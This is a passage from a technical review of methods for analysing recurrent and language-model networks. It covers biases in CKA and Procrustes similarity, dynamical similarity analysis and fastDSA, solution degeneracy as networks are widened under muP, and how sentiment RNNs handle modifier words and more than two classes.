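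This is partly the problem of very large activations again. Delisle and Tan found that the first component holds 97% of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2, so the percentages in the table mostly measure how well the projection preserves a few huge values. Salfati's explanation is also shaky. Salfati defines importance as variance times sensitivity and reports that sensitivity is about the same in every direction. Importance would then follow variance, which is the opposite of the finding. A more likely explanation is that sensitivity was measured by changing the state slightly, whereas the projection removes hundreds of directions completely.

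The leading components can still affect what a network does. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing them from a language model's states while it answered multiple-choice questions. Without the top component at one layer, the model dropped its usual answer format and replied directly. Without the top three, it began to write out a rationale for each option. Removing a component can show that it matters, but a low-dimensional explanation also implies that the other directions can be ignored. To test that, the analyst must keep only the directions in the picture and check whether the network still behaves as before.

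## Measuring whether two networks compute in the same way

Researchers can compare two or three networks by plotting their states and listing their fixed points. To compare hundreds of networks, or a small network with a large one, they need a numerical measure of similarity. Geometric measures compare where the states of two networks lie, and dynamical measures compare how those states change over time. Two networks can be similar by one kind of measure and different by the other.

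### Where states lie and how they evolve

For a geometric comparison, the analyst gives both networks the same $P$ inputs, saves one state per input from each, and subtracts the mean. Procrustes analysis rotates one set of states to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. Canonical correlation analysis finds pairs of weighted sums, one from each network, that rise and fall together across the inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its common linear form, takes the dot product of every pair of states within each network and measures how well the two resulting tables agree. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two networks' states for input $i$,

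$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (x_i \cdot x_j)(y_i \cdot y_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (x_i \cdot x_j)^2 \; \sum_{i,j} (y_i \cdot y_j)^2}}$$

The score is 1 when the tables are proportional. Rotating all of one network's states or multiplying them by a constant doesn't change the score, and the two networks can have different widths.

These measures don't depend on how a network arrived at its states. For example, one single-unit network might keep its full state at every step, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, while another keeps only half, $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$. If the first receives the inputs 1, 0, 0 and the second receives 1, 0.5, 0.5, both have the states 1, 1, 1. Randomly nudging the state reveals the difference, because the nudge persists in the first network and halves at every step in the second.

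Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues ran a larger version of this example in *Beyond Geometry*, the paper that introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA). They simulated 100 noisy networks of each of three types: two stable states, a line attractor and a single stable point. They chose the inputs so that the average trajectories were indistinguishable. Procrustes analysis of these averages could not separate the types, but a simple classifier using DSA distances did so almost perfectly. The comparison somewhat favoured DSA, because it used individual trajectories, in which the noise supplies the nudges.

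For the reverse case, they trained 240 networks of 50 units, spanning four architectures, on the 3-bit flip-flop task. All the networks had eight stable states arranged like the corners of a cube, but their trajectories differed in shape. Procrustes distances grouped the networks by architecture. DSA distances were close to zero, and a classifier using them could identify the architecture hardly better than chance.

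### Why unrelated wide networks look alike

Two unrelated networks, each with $n$ independent Gaussian units of variance 1, should have a CKA of 0. But the sums in the formula include the dot product of each state with itself, and these self-pairs bias the estimate, as they do for the participation ratio.

A state's dot product with itself is about $n$ in both networks. The dot product of two different states averages 0, and its square averages $n$. The top of the fraction therefore receives about $n^2$ from each of the $P$ self-pairs and, on average, nothing from the other pairs. Each sum at the bottom receives $Pn^2$ from the self-pairs and about $P^2 n$ from the rest, so

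$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{Pn^2}{Pn^2 + P^2 n} = \frac{n}{n+P}$$

| Units in each network | Inputs | CKA of unrelated networks |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 128 | 512 | 0.20 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 512 | 0.89 |

A researcher who widened the networks but still used only 512 inputs could conclude that wide networks learn the same solution, even if the networks had nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that Procrustes scores also depend on the ratio of width to number of inputs. Canonical correlation analysis fails completely when there are more units than inputs, because it can then always find weighted sums of each network's units that match perfectly.

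Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found the bias in real data too. They compared image-recognition networks with magnetic recordings of people's brain activity, using the same pictures for both. When they shuffled the recordings, so that the network's response to one picture was paired with the brain's response to another, the standard score stayed the same.

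### The debiased estimator and its limits

The debiased estimator removes the self-pairs and the effects of subtracting the mean, much as the corrected participation ratio does. For the unrelated networks, the numerator and the score then both average 0 at any width. In the brain comparison, the debiased score was zero for both the shuffled and the correctly ordered recordings, so the high standard score was no evidence that the networks and the brain responded alike to the pictures.

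Debiasing removes the error due to having too few inputs, but not the error due to having too few units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that if each set of $Q$ units is a sample from a larger population with effective dimension $\gamma$, then

$$\text{debiased CKA} \approx \frac{\text{true CKA}}{1 + (\gamma - 1)/Q}$$

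This can also matter for artificial networks, even though the analyst can record every unit, because in some theories of very wide networks the units behave like random draws from one distribution. If two networks draw their units from the same distribution and its effective dimension is 50, they score 0.67 with 100 units each, 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.995 with 10,000. The rise comes entirely from sampling, but could easily be mistaken for convergence on a shared solution. Chun and colleagues' estimator corrects for the sampling of both inputs and units. They split the electrodes in one brain region into two sets, which should give a score of 1. Their estimator came close to 1 even with few electrodes, while the usual estimators gave much lower scores.

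Gröger and colleagues' more general remedy is to measure the chance level directly. They repeatedly shuffle which input goes with which state in one network, recompute the score each time, and treat the value that only 5% of shuffles exceed as the new zero. If that value is 0.89 and the real score is 0.92, the calibrated score is $(0.92-0.89)/(1-0.89) \approx 0.27$.

The same procedure can correct for searching for the best-matching layers. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. A 64-layer model and a 93-layer model have 5,952 pairs of layers, and the highest of that many independent random scores lies about 3.7 standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. Each shuffle therefore has to include the whole search. *What Converges in the Platonic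 Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes doing this with 500 shuffles per pair of models.

According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, come to represent the world more similarly as they grow. Gröger and colleagues found that after calibration, most of this convergence disappeared from global measures such as CKA, but models still matched in which inputs were nearest neighbours. The chance level for this nearest-neighbour measure is $k/(P-1)$ with $k$ neighbours among $P$ inputs, or about 0.02 for ten neighbours among 512 inputs, and doesn't depend on network width.

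Comparing recurrent networks raises another problem if the analyst uses a state from every time step. As Chen and colleagues point out, geometric comparisons assume independent samples, and successive states are not independent. This can make even two unrelated random walks score as nearly identical. In both walks, the dot product of the states at steps $s$ and $t$ is roughly $n$ times the smaller of $s$ and $t$, so the two tables of dot products agree almost everywhere, not just where a state is paired with itself. For long walks, the CKA is about $n/(n+3.5)$, which is 0.97 for 100 units and 0.9997 for 10,000, and debiasing hardly changes it.

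Shuffling single time steps makes the estimated chance level far too low, because it destroys the smoothness that produced the high score. Taking one state per trial or shuffling whole trials is safer.

### Dynamical similarity analysis, step by step

DSA compares the rules by which two networks' states change over time. It relies on Koopman operator theory, which describes a nonlinear system with a linear rule acting on a larger set of variables. The exact rule may need infinitely many variables, so DSA approximates it with a finite number.

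The analyst first extends each saved state with the states from several earlier steps, a technique known as delay embedding. To see why this helps, take a single number that oscillates as $x_t = \cos(\omega t)$. Its current value doesn't determine the next one, because it passes through 0.5 both on the way up and on the way down. With one earlier value as well, a linear rule is exact:

$$x_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,x_t - x_{t-1}$$

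Next, the analyst compresses the extended states to their $r$ leading directions, giving a shorter list $v_t$. The network's fitted linear operator is the $r$-by-$r$ matrix $A$, fitted by least squares so that $v_{t+1} \approx A\,v_t$. The two networks can have different widths, but $r$ must be the same for both.

Finally, an optimiser looks for the orthogonal matrix $C$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that brings the two operators closest together:

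$$d = \min_{C}\; \lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1} \rVert_F$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $C$ appears on both sides because rotating a pattern of motion means rotating both the positions and the arrows that show where each position goes next.

The update matrix of the two-unit tally network has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. In a second network, one unit keeps the tally and the other unit's value halves at every step. A 45-degree rotation turns one matrix into the other, so the DSA distance between the networks is 0. If the tally in the second network leaks by 1% per step, the distance is only 0.01, but the tally now decays with a time constant of about 100 steps instead of lasting indefinitely. Two networks can therefore have a small DSA distance and still differ greatly in memory.

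Most of the computation goes into the alignment. Ostrow, Eisen and Kozachkov explain in their software guide, *DSA*, that each network needs only one fit, but each pair of networks needs its own alignment. No formula gives the best $C$ directly, so it has to be found iteratively. Each iteration takes on the order of $r^3$ operations, and the score typically settled after about 200 iterations. One comparison took between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a V100 graphics processor. The 240 flip-flop networks make 28,680 pairs, which would take about ten days at 30 seconds each.

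Width affects the embedding more than the alignment. With 75 delays, as in the flip-flop analysis, each extended state of a 4,096-unit network would contain over 307,000 numbers, and 10,000 such states would take up 12 gigabytes. Ostrow and colleagues avoided this problem by first reducing the activity of their 50-unit networks to 10 principal components.

### fastDSA and its known-answer tests

*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster version, fastDSA. It chooses the rank $r$ automatically, keeping only the directions whose singular values exceed a threshold from random matrix theory. On a chaotic three-variable system projected into 128 dimensions, it correctly chose 3. When it finds different ranks for two networks, fastDSA uses the larger one, because dropping a real direction increased the prediction error more than keeping a spurious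 one.

The automatically chosen rank can be too high when there is little noise. For a network whose stable states form a one-dimensional ring or line, the chosen ranks were 156 and 174 at the two lowest noise levels and 29 at the highest. An alignment can therefore need a large matrix even when the structure of interest is simple.

The original optimiser makes $C$ exactly orthogonal again after every update, which takes up much of the running time. Behrad and colleagues tried three alternatives on pairs of random matrices ranging from 2 by 2 to 256 by 256. One matrix in each pair was a rotated copy of the other, so the true distance was 0.

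| Optimiser | How it handles the orthogonality requirement | Running time | Accuracy as the matrices grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised | Penalises departures, then corrects $C$ at the end | Shortest, by a small margin | Gets worse |
| Riemannian | Keeps every update within the set of orthogonal matrices | Longer than DSA's for large matrices | Gets worse |
| Landing | Lets $C$ drift slightly and keeps pulling it back | Close to the regularised version's | Improves |

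As the matrices grew beyond the smallest sizes, the regularised and Riemannian versions quickly became less likely to give a distance below 0.001. The Landing version gave distances below 0.001 more often than the original DSA, and Behrad and colleagues recommend it for most uses. However, all the matrices were symmetric. Symmetric matrices can't produce smooth rotation, or displacements that grow before they shrink, so the optimisers may perform differently on operators fitted to real networks.

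The main test of the whole method used ring attractors, closed loops of stable states on which a network can store an angle, such as the direction an animal's head is facing. The networks had 100 to 250 units. Behrad and colleagues cut the ring open by removing neurons at one end, and described the result by

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{c}{\ell}$$

where $c$ is the number of neurons they removed and $\ell$ is the distance over which neurons connect. At $\alpha = 1$ the network has a ring attractor, and at any lower value it has a line attractor. The correct answer is therefore known in advance. The distance from the network with $\alpha = 0$ should stay small while $\alpha$ rises and jump when the ring closes.

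DSA and all three versions of fastDSA rose sharply as $\alpha$ approached 1, but Procrustes analysis didn't. In the original DSA study, the jump came at about $\alpha = 0.9$. Ostrow and colleagues had expected it slightly before $\alpha$ reached 1 because noise can carry activity across a small gap.

A companion test bent the ring without cutting it, which changes the geometry but leaves the attractor a ring. The DSA and fastDSA distances stayed nearly constant, while the Procrustes distance grew. Both tests are necessary because a measure that always returned 0 would pass the bending test, and one that increased with any change would pass the cutting test.

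FastDSA was about 15 times faster than DSA in both tests, according to the paper's results section, although the discussion section gives a figure of 150 times for the bending test. FastDSA needed more iterations, but each took much less time.

Comparing only the operators' eigenvalues takes even less compute. In the cutting test, this shortcut was less sensitive than fastDSA and got worse as noise increased. It would also miss the difference between the matrix from the section on fixed points, which has 0.5 on the diagonal and 10 in the corner, and a matrix with 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Their eigenvalues are identical, but the DSA distance between them is 10.

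### Same dynamics, large distance

DSA passes the bending test but may still respond to other changes of shape. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, tested it on a number that moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 0.5 at every step. They made a second version of this system by relabelling the numbers with a smooth, wavy function. The two systems are conjugate, meaning that relabelling the states of one gives exactly the rule of the other, so a measure of shared dynamics should return a distance of 0 between them.

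The DSA distance, divided by the square root of the rank, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the waves became stronger or more numerous. Raising the rank didn't solve the problem. DSA compresses each system separately, and the two compressions kept directions that no rotation could match up.

Comparing Koopman operators can also make different systems look the same. Suppose two systems have endless sequences of symbols as their states, and each update shifts the sequence by one place. One system uses two symbols and the other uses three. After $k$ steps, $2^k$ states of the first system return to themselves, compared with $3^k$ of the second, so the systems can't be conjugate. Yet an orthogonal alignment matches their Koopman operators exactly. This proof concerns infinite operators, and it is less clear how often the problem arises among trained networks.

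Godara and colleagues propose considering only alignments that correspond to an actual relabelling of states. In the wavy test, the resulting distance never exceeded about 0.08. But they supplied a family of relabellings that included the correct one, and nobody knows which family to supply for two large networks. DFORM learns such a relabelling and avoids DSA's linear approximation, but it is hard to scale to wide networks.

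### Reaching the size of a language model

The largest ring networks in the fastDSA tests had 250 units. Kimi K3 has a width of 7,168 between layers, and its recurrent state contains 108.5 million numbers. Aligning two operators of rank 4,096 takes about 4,096 times as many operations per iteration as aligning two of rank 256, but it might be feasible for a few pairs of models. An operator for Kimi K3's entire recurrent state would be as large as its full Jacobian, which is too large to be practical.

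A language model also receives a new token at every step. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues note that DSA doesn't consider how inputs affect the dynamics. In the one-unit example above, the leaky network could be mistaken for a perfect store because its input replaced what it lost. The same researchers have developed a version of DSA that separates the effects of input from the recurrent dynamics.

Researchers commonly deal with width by first reducing the states with PCA. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels over Symbols*, did so even for networks with 128 to 256 units. They used DSA to compare networks trained on realistic images with networks trained on symbolic descriptions. When the symbol-trained networks received images, their dynamics differed from those of image-trained networks no more than image-trained networks with different random starts differed from one another. Findings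 of no extra difference are the most at risk from PCA, because it may have removed the difference.

Reduction was reasonable for the flip-flop networks, since the first three components held 95.9% of the variance and the task required storing three bits, but it isn't safe in general. Suppose a 4,096-unit network has 20 directions of unrelated activity with variance 100 each, and a tally with variance 1 along another direction. The first 20 components keep 99.95% of the variance and discard the tally. If two such networks differ only in that the tally leaks in one of them, DSA on those components will give a distance close to 0.

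Delay embedding sometimes helps because, under Takens' theorem, enough delays of a partial recording can reconstruct the whole system. But this requires the missing part to influence the recorded part, and the tally doesn't influence the other 20 directions. Even when the missing part has some influence, noise may hide it. The very large activations in language models increase the danger by dominating the variance.

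An analyst can check whether distances settle as the number of components rises. A stronger check is to test the method on full-width networks with known differences, using the same reduction, delays and rank as in the real comparison. The analyst could plant a running tally in two copies of a wide network, make it leak in one of them, and bend the states of a third copy without changing its dynamics. If the method misses the leak, a small distance between two real models is little evidence that they compute in the same way. A large distance between real models is equally weak evidence that they compute differently if the bend alone produces a large distance.

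## What changes when the network is widened

An explanation of one trained network is more useful if other networks that learn the same task work the same way. Networks that start from different random weights don't always do so. Researchers call this variation among equally good networks solution degeneracy. If a mechanism appears in one 100-unit network but not in another, there is little reason to expect it in a network of 10,000 units.

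### Similar fixed points, different geometry

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* covered 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. The networks spanned all combinations of four architectures, two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three widths (64, 128 and 256 units) and four penalties on large weights, with 30 random seeds per combination. A seed determines the starting weights and the other random choices in training.

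SVCCA compares the geometry of networks' states using canonical correlation analysis, after discarding directions with little variance. Its scores grouped the networks by architecture and activation function. On one task, trained ReLU networks resembled untrained ReLU networks more than they resembled tanh networks.

The arrangement of fixed points varied much less. On the 3-bit flip-flop, all four architectures had much the same fixed points and routes between them. On the third task, adding up one of two noisy signals, every architecture learned an approximate line attractor. But vanilla networks stored the total in a single mode with an eigenvalue near 1, while gated networks spread it over many modes.

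This comparison of fixed points works only if both networks have the same number, so the researchers discarded networks with an unusual number, less than 10% of the total. The restriction could matter more in a test of width, because a wider network might gain saddles that hardly affect its outputs. The method would then exclude the wider network instead of measuring how much it differed. The study also grouped its results by architecture and activation function, so it shows little about the effect of width.

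### One task, several solutions

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*. For each of three tasks, they trained 400 vanilla networks with 20 to 50 units each. In one task, the network receives two pulses 20 to 50 steps apart and has to produce a third after the same interval. Some networks passed through the same sequence of states during both intervals, while others used a different region of the state space for each.

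Both kinds of network did the task well, but they behaved differently outside the training range. If the second pulse came too late, a network that reused one path could respond before the pulse arrived, because the path led straight to the response. Four types of solution accounted for 93% of the 400 networks. In another task, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, some networks stored the first pulse at slow points and others stored it in cycles.

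Architecture affected which solutions appeared. The most common solution type among GRUs on the interval task never occurred in the 400 vanilla networks, although some other types occurred in every architecture.

Turner and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the conflict with the 2019 study. A flip-flop network has to give an informative output at every step, whereas their own networks had to do so only at the end of a trial, which leaves more freedom before then. On the task of adding up one of two signals, they found only differences of degree, which supports this explanation. However, their main networks were also smaller than those in the 2019 study, and they left the effect of size for later work.

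### Why widening can make training lazy

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of width directly in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. Widening a network can also change how it learns, so they had to account for that.

In lazy training, the hidden states hardly change, and the network solves the task by recombining its initial random features. Feature learning instead reshapes the hidden states to suit the task. In a plain-language account, Huang and Rajan (2026) compare a lazy network to a student who plugs numbers into a memorised formula.

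A rough calculation shows how width can encourage lazy learning. The output is a weighted sum over $n$ units, and the readout weights conventionally start with a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. To change the output by 1, each unit has to shift by only $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the helpful direction, because the $n$ contributions of $1/\sqrt{n} \times 1/\sqrt{n}$ add up to 1. That shift is 0.1 in a 100-unit network but only 0.001 in a million-unit network. The wide network can therefore learn the task while keeping nearly all of its random starting features, which differ from seed to seed.

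Maximal update parameterisation (muP) is a set of scaling rules that prevents this. As *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs* (2025) explains, the rules keep both the activations and their change after a training step at about the same size as the width grows. For recurrent networks, Huang and colleagues write the output $f$ and the state $h$ as

$$f = \frac{1}{\gamma n}\, w \cdot \phi(h), \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = -h + s\,J\,\phi(h) + Ux$$

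where $w$, $J$ and $U$ are the readout, recurrent and input weights, $\phi$ is tanh, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of feature learning. The remaining rules depend on the optimiser. The table gives them for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and for Adam, which rescales each weight's step so that it hardly depends on the size of the gradient.

| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent factor $s$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/n$ |
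| Starting variance of each entry of $J$ | 1 | $n$ |
| Learning rate | $\eta_0 \gamma^2 n$ | $\eta_0 \gamma$ |

The output is now divided by $n$, and the entries of $w$ are about 1 in size, so every unit has to shift by about $\gamma$ to change the output by 1, whatever the width. The states therefore have to change more when $\gamma$ is larger.

The recurrent rules balance the contributions of random and learned weights to each unit's input. In a 100-unit network, the effective weights $sJ$ start at a size of about 0.1, and their contributions largely cancel, leaving a total of about 1. Learned changes of 0.01 per weight also total 1 if their contributions all have the same sign. With 10,000 units, the initial weights are about 0.01 and the learned changes 0.0001, and both totals are still about 1. Under Adam, each effective weight moves by about $\eta/n$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning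 rate and $n$ is the number of units. This scaling has the same form as the inverse law that Kurtkaya and colleagues found for the largest usable learning rate.

### Do wider networks agree more?

Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 vanilla networks, with 50 seeds for each condition. The tasks were the flip-flop, sine waves, comparing two pulses across a delay, and path integration (tracking a position from speed and direction). They stopped training each network soon after it reached a fixed error for its task, so the networks they compared were about equally good. The main test of width used networks of 64, 128 and 256 units on all four tasks, 600 networks in total.

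They compared the networks at three levels. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial (or of the delay, in the comparison task) and measured how much the error varied between seeds. For dynamics, they averaged the DSA distance over all 1,225 pairs of networks in each condition. For weights, they used

$$d(W_1, W_2) = \min_P \lVert W_1 - P^{\top} W_2 P \rVert_F$$

where $P$ reorders the units, since their numbering is arbitrary. They divided this distance by the number of weights.

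With muP and $\gamma = 1$, wider networks were more similar to one another at all three levels on all four tasks. A sweep over 12 widths from 32 to 512 units on the 3-bit flip-flop showed the same trend in weights and dynamics, as did networks trained to predict a chaotic system.

Two checks support this result. On the flip-flop task, the final training error varied between seeds by 3.8%, 4.2% and 3.5% of its average at the three widths, so more uniform errors don't explain why the wider networks had more similar dynamics. To check that muP had kept feature learning constant, the researchers measured kernel alignment, which compares how the weights affect the outputs before and after training. It changed by less than 0.1 across widths on every task except the comparison task, where wider networks were slightly lazier. That should have made their dynamics less similar, because lazier networks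 had less similar dynamics at a fixed width.

Stronger feature learning, however, made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights more different, and their behaviour on longer trials more variable. Networks that agree on the training task may therefore still differ in unfamiliar conditions.

Huang and colleagues warn that widening networks trained without muP often makes them lazier, which can increase disagreement between them. In their own experiments without muP, this happened on only one of four tasks, the flip-flop, where the widest networks were notably lazier and their dynamics differed more. On the other three tasks, the strength of feature learning stayed stable and wider networks agreed more. Researchers who don't measure laziness therefore can't tell whether their results come from width itself or from lazier learning.

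The evidence is weakest for the weights, because the distance between networks is divided by the number of weights. Two unrelated random networks whose effective weights have variance $1/n$ are about $\sqrt{2n}$ apart, ignoring the small reduction from reordering units. Dividing by $n^2$ gives $\sqrt{2}/n^{1.5}$, which falls eightfold between 64 and 256 units although the networks have nothing in common. If the comparison uses the unscaled matrix $J$ from the Adam rules, the result still halves. Huang and colleagues declined to compare the size of weight changes across widths because they saw no obvious way to normalise it. Measuring untrained networks at each width would show how much of the trend is real.

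The result for dynamics doesn't have this problem. The researchers also split the data from single networks in half and compared the halves, which gave distances about a tenth as large as those between networks. But an average distance doesn't show how many types of solution there are. Suppose 45 of 50 networks use one solution and five use another, with a distance of 1 between types and 0.2 within each type. The average distance is 0.35. If widening cuts the distance within each type to 0.05, the average falls to 0.22, even though five of the 50 networks still work differently. Huang and colleagues list tasks with several distinct solutions as a subject for future work.

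When they measured geometry with SVCCA instead, they found no consistent trend with width. That fits the 2019 finding that geometry and dynamics can vary separately, so any claim that wider networks are more alike has to specify the measure.

Networks with identical dynamics can still differ in how they learn. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes two linear networks with the same hidden dynamics and outputs but different connections. Noise in the input didn't distinguish them, but when the researchers trained both on a new task, only one network's learning stalled for a while.

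### Solutions that ordinary training doesn't find

Networks might agree because the task allows only one solution, or because training favours one of many. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this with a method called Iterative Neural Similarity Deflation. They first trained a reference network in the usual way, then trained a second one to minimise

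$$\text{task error} + \lambda \times r^2(\text{new} \rightarrow \text{reference})$$

where $r^2$ is the share of the reference network's activity that a linear formula can predict from the new network's activity. The penalty ignores the directions that the readout uses, since any network that does the task must have similar activity there. A third network then paid the same penalty for resembling either of the first two.

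The penalty measures how well the new network predicts the reference. If it had measured the reverse, the new network could have kept the old solution in a few dimensions and filled the rest with irrelevant activity.

All the networks had 128 units. For each of three tasks, the researchers also trained 40 ordinary networks with various seeds and sizes of starting weights, and all of these, unlike the penalised networks, found the usual solution. On the 3-bit flip-flop, the first penalised network had no fixed point that stabilised any of the eight memories, and its state oscillated instead. The second had an unstable fixed point at each corner of the cube. Both did the task with slight imperfections.

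The alternatives were usually worse under the training conditions but sometimes better in difficult ones. The second flip-flop network did moderately better than the ordinary ones when noise was high. On a task that required remembering an angle, the first alternative did significantly better when both the noise and the memory load were high, and worse when the load was low. There were only one or two alternative networks per task, but they are enough to show that stable fixed points aren't necessary. If 50 seeds all produce the same attractor, the agreement is evidence about the training procedure as well as the task, and a large model trained differently might store its memories in another way.

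In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) examined what might favour one kind of solution over another. Their simplest network is linear and must reproduce a number after a delay $\tau$. Penalising large weights leads to a single persistent mode, much like a line attractor, and so does gradient descent from small starting weights. Penalising activity instead leads to a chain of modes that passes the signal along and amplifies it just before the readout.

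Width affects these solutions differently. If the activity cost is the squared length of the state added up over time, then for a network with $n$ units it satisfies

$$\text{activity cost} \geq \frac{\tau}{n}$$

and a long chain can achieve about $\pi\tau/n$. With a delay of 10, the chain costs about 0.63 for 50 units and 0.03 for 1,000. A single decaying mode along the readout costs at least $e\tau \approx 27$ at any width. A wide network can therefore use a solution that is unavailable to a small one.

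Whether it will do so depends on the other penalties. The chain needs large weights, and if $\lambda$ is how heavily weights are penalised relative to activity, the best chain length grows roughly as $\lambda^{-1/4}\tau^{3/4}$. This length doesn't depend on $n$, so once the network is wide enough to hold the best chain, adding units doesn't favour a longer one. $\lambda$ would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 to make the best chain ten times as long. Low activity also makes the output more sensitive to noise, because the product of the activity penalty and the noise sensitivity is at least $\tau^2$. With a delay of 10, cutting the activity penalty to 0.1 raises the sensitivity to at least 1,000.

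The two kinds of solution can look alike in a PCA plot. In the linear networks with low activity, many modes contributed to the computation, but the effective dimension stayed small because the amplified activity near the readout dominated the variance. The directions with the most variance weren't the ones that most influenced the output. In nonlinear networks of 80 units, stable fixed points disappeared once the penalty on weights fell below a critical value. These experiments used at most 128 units, so the prediction for very wide networks depends on the mathematics of the linear case.

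### From 512 units to millions

The flip-flop sweep from 32 to 512 units covers four doublings of width. It takes almost four more to get from 512 units to the 7,168 values that Kimi K3 passes between layers, and almost 18 to get from 512 to the 108.5 million numbers in its recurrent state. A trend can change a great deal over that range. Suppose the average distance between networks is 0.50 at 64 units, 0.35 at 128 and 0.25 at 256. The curve $4/\sqrt{n}$ fits these invented figures, and so does a curve that levels off at 0.1. The two curves differ by less than 0.01 at 128 units and by about 0.015 at 512, but at a million units the first predicts a distance of 0.004 and the second 0.1.

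In theory, networks trained from different seeds should agree more as they get wider. Under muP, each unit's learning depends on averages over all the others, and random variation in such an average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, from about 0.125 at 64 units to 0.001 at a million. However, training can amplify small differences. If a difference doubles every 100 training steps, it reaches a size of 1 after 300 steps in the small network and after about 1,000 in the large one. Widening the network would then only delay the point at which two seeds diverge.

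*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) provides evidence for both effects. In vision and language tasks, sufficiently wide networks learned similar functions and representations, but systematic deviations appeared later in training or after many repetitions of the data. The researchers caution that their result holds for a fixed training time, but developers usually train larger models on more data.

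Experiments on networks without recurrence also suggest that extra width may be mostly redundant. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) describes "student" networks of various widths that learned to imitate a fixed "teacher". Once the student was as wide as the teacher, the number of weight directions needed to recover its behaviour grew much more slowly with added width. The researchers suggest that measurements on a small model might therefore help predict how far a larger one can be compressed. A few hundred units may be more than enough for a flip-flop task, but nobody knows how many are enough for continuing arbitrary text.

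Width can also make it easier to gradually change the weights of one trained network into those of another, trained separately, while keeping the error low. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) reviews several proofs of this and notes that they don't generally guarantee a low error along the straight line between two networks. A low-error path also wouldn't show that the networks at its ends use the same mechanism. In Turner and colleagues' simplest example, with only two units, some solutions lay on a continuous surface in weight space, but the type of dynamics changed along it.

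Developers usually train their largest models only once, so nobody can measure how well those models agree across seeds. Training 50 copies of a frontier model would cost about 50 times as much as training one, so a more practical test would be to train smaller versions of the same design at several widths, with several seeds each, and count the types of solution as well as average the distances. An analyst can still test an explanation of a single large model by changing its state and watching its output, but a successful test wouldn't show that a second training run would produce the same mechanism.

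## What changes when the task becomes harder

A wider network may still be doing a very simple task. The sentiment networks chose between two answers, mostly by adding up positive and negative words. Since 2020, researchers have tried the same methods on harder tasks, and some have worked better than others.

### Words that change the effect of other words

The first complication was context. To explain how networks handle words such as "not" and "extremely", Maheswaranathan and Sussillo started with an artificial language whose rules they set themselves. Each ordinary word had a value from −2 to 2, an intensifier doubled the value of the next word, and a negator reversed the sign of the next four. They trained a GRU to report the running total. It learned a line attractor. An intensifier pushed its state off the line for one step and a negator for four, as the rules required.

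In real reviews, nobody knows beforehand which words are modifiers. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore took the 10,000 most common words and measured how much each one changed the input Jacobian, $J^{\text{inp}}$, which determines how the state responds to the next word. Large changes came from "not", "never" and "very", but also from less obvious words such as "zero" and "poisoning". They could approximate the changes by

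$$J^{\text{inp}}(h) \approx J^{\text{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{p} \big(m_p \cdot (h - h^*)\big)\, A_p$$

where $h^*$ is a point on the line attractor. The bracket measures how far the state has moved off the line in direction $m_p$, and the matrix $A_p$ is the resulting change in how the network treats each word. One such term captured 83% of the variation across modifiers, and three captured 98%.

Adding a third number, $m$, to the two-unit tally network illustrates this. The word "not" sets $m$ to 1, after which $m$ decays, and a word of value $v$ changes the tally by $v(1-2m)$. A good word straight after "not" therefore counts as −1. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found an average time constant of 4.3 words for the slower of the GRU's two main modifier directions. If $m$ has the same time constant, the good word counts as −0.26 when two words separate it from "not", and as roughly 0 when three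 do.

Linearisation was still useful here, but only when repeated at states away from the fixed points. The explanation also became more complex, as the improved bag-of-words model needed 400 modifier words, three extra sets of word weights, and special treatment of the beginning and end of a review. For example, the GRU's starting state acted like an intensifier, and removing that effect made the network misclassify 68 more test reviews, lowering accuracy by 0.17 percentage points.

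### More than two classes

Later in 2020, Aitken and colleagues asked what replaces the line attractor when there are more than two classes. They trained GRUs, LSTMs and UGRNNs with 256 units (512 for the LSTM, counting its memory cells) on news, encyclopedia entries, reviews and Reddit comments. The table shows how many dimensions the networks used to accumulate evidence.

| Task | Data | Dimensions |
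|---|---|---|
| Unordered topics | Artificial text, 2 to 10 classes | One fewer than the number of classes |
| Unordered topics | AG News (30,000 training texts per class) and DBPedia (40,000), 3 or 4 classes | 2 or 3 |
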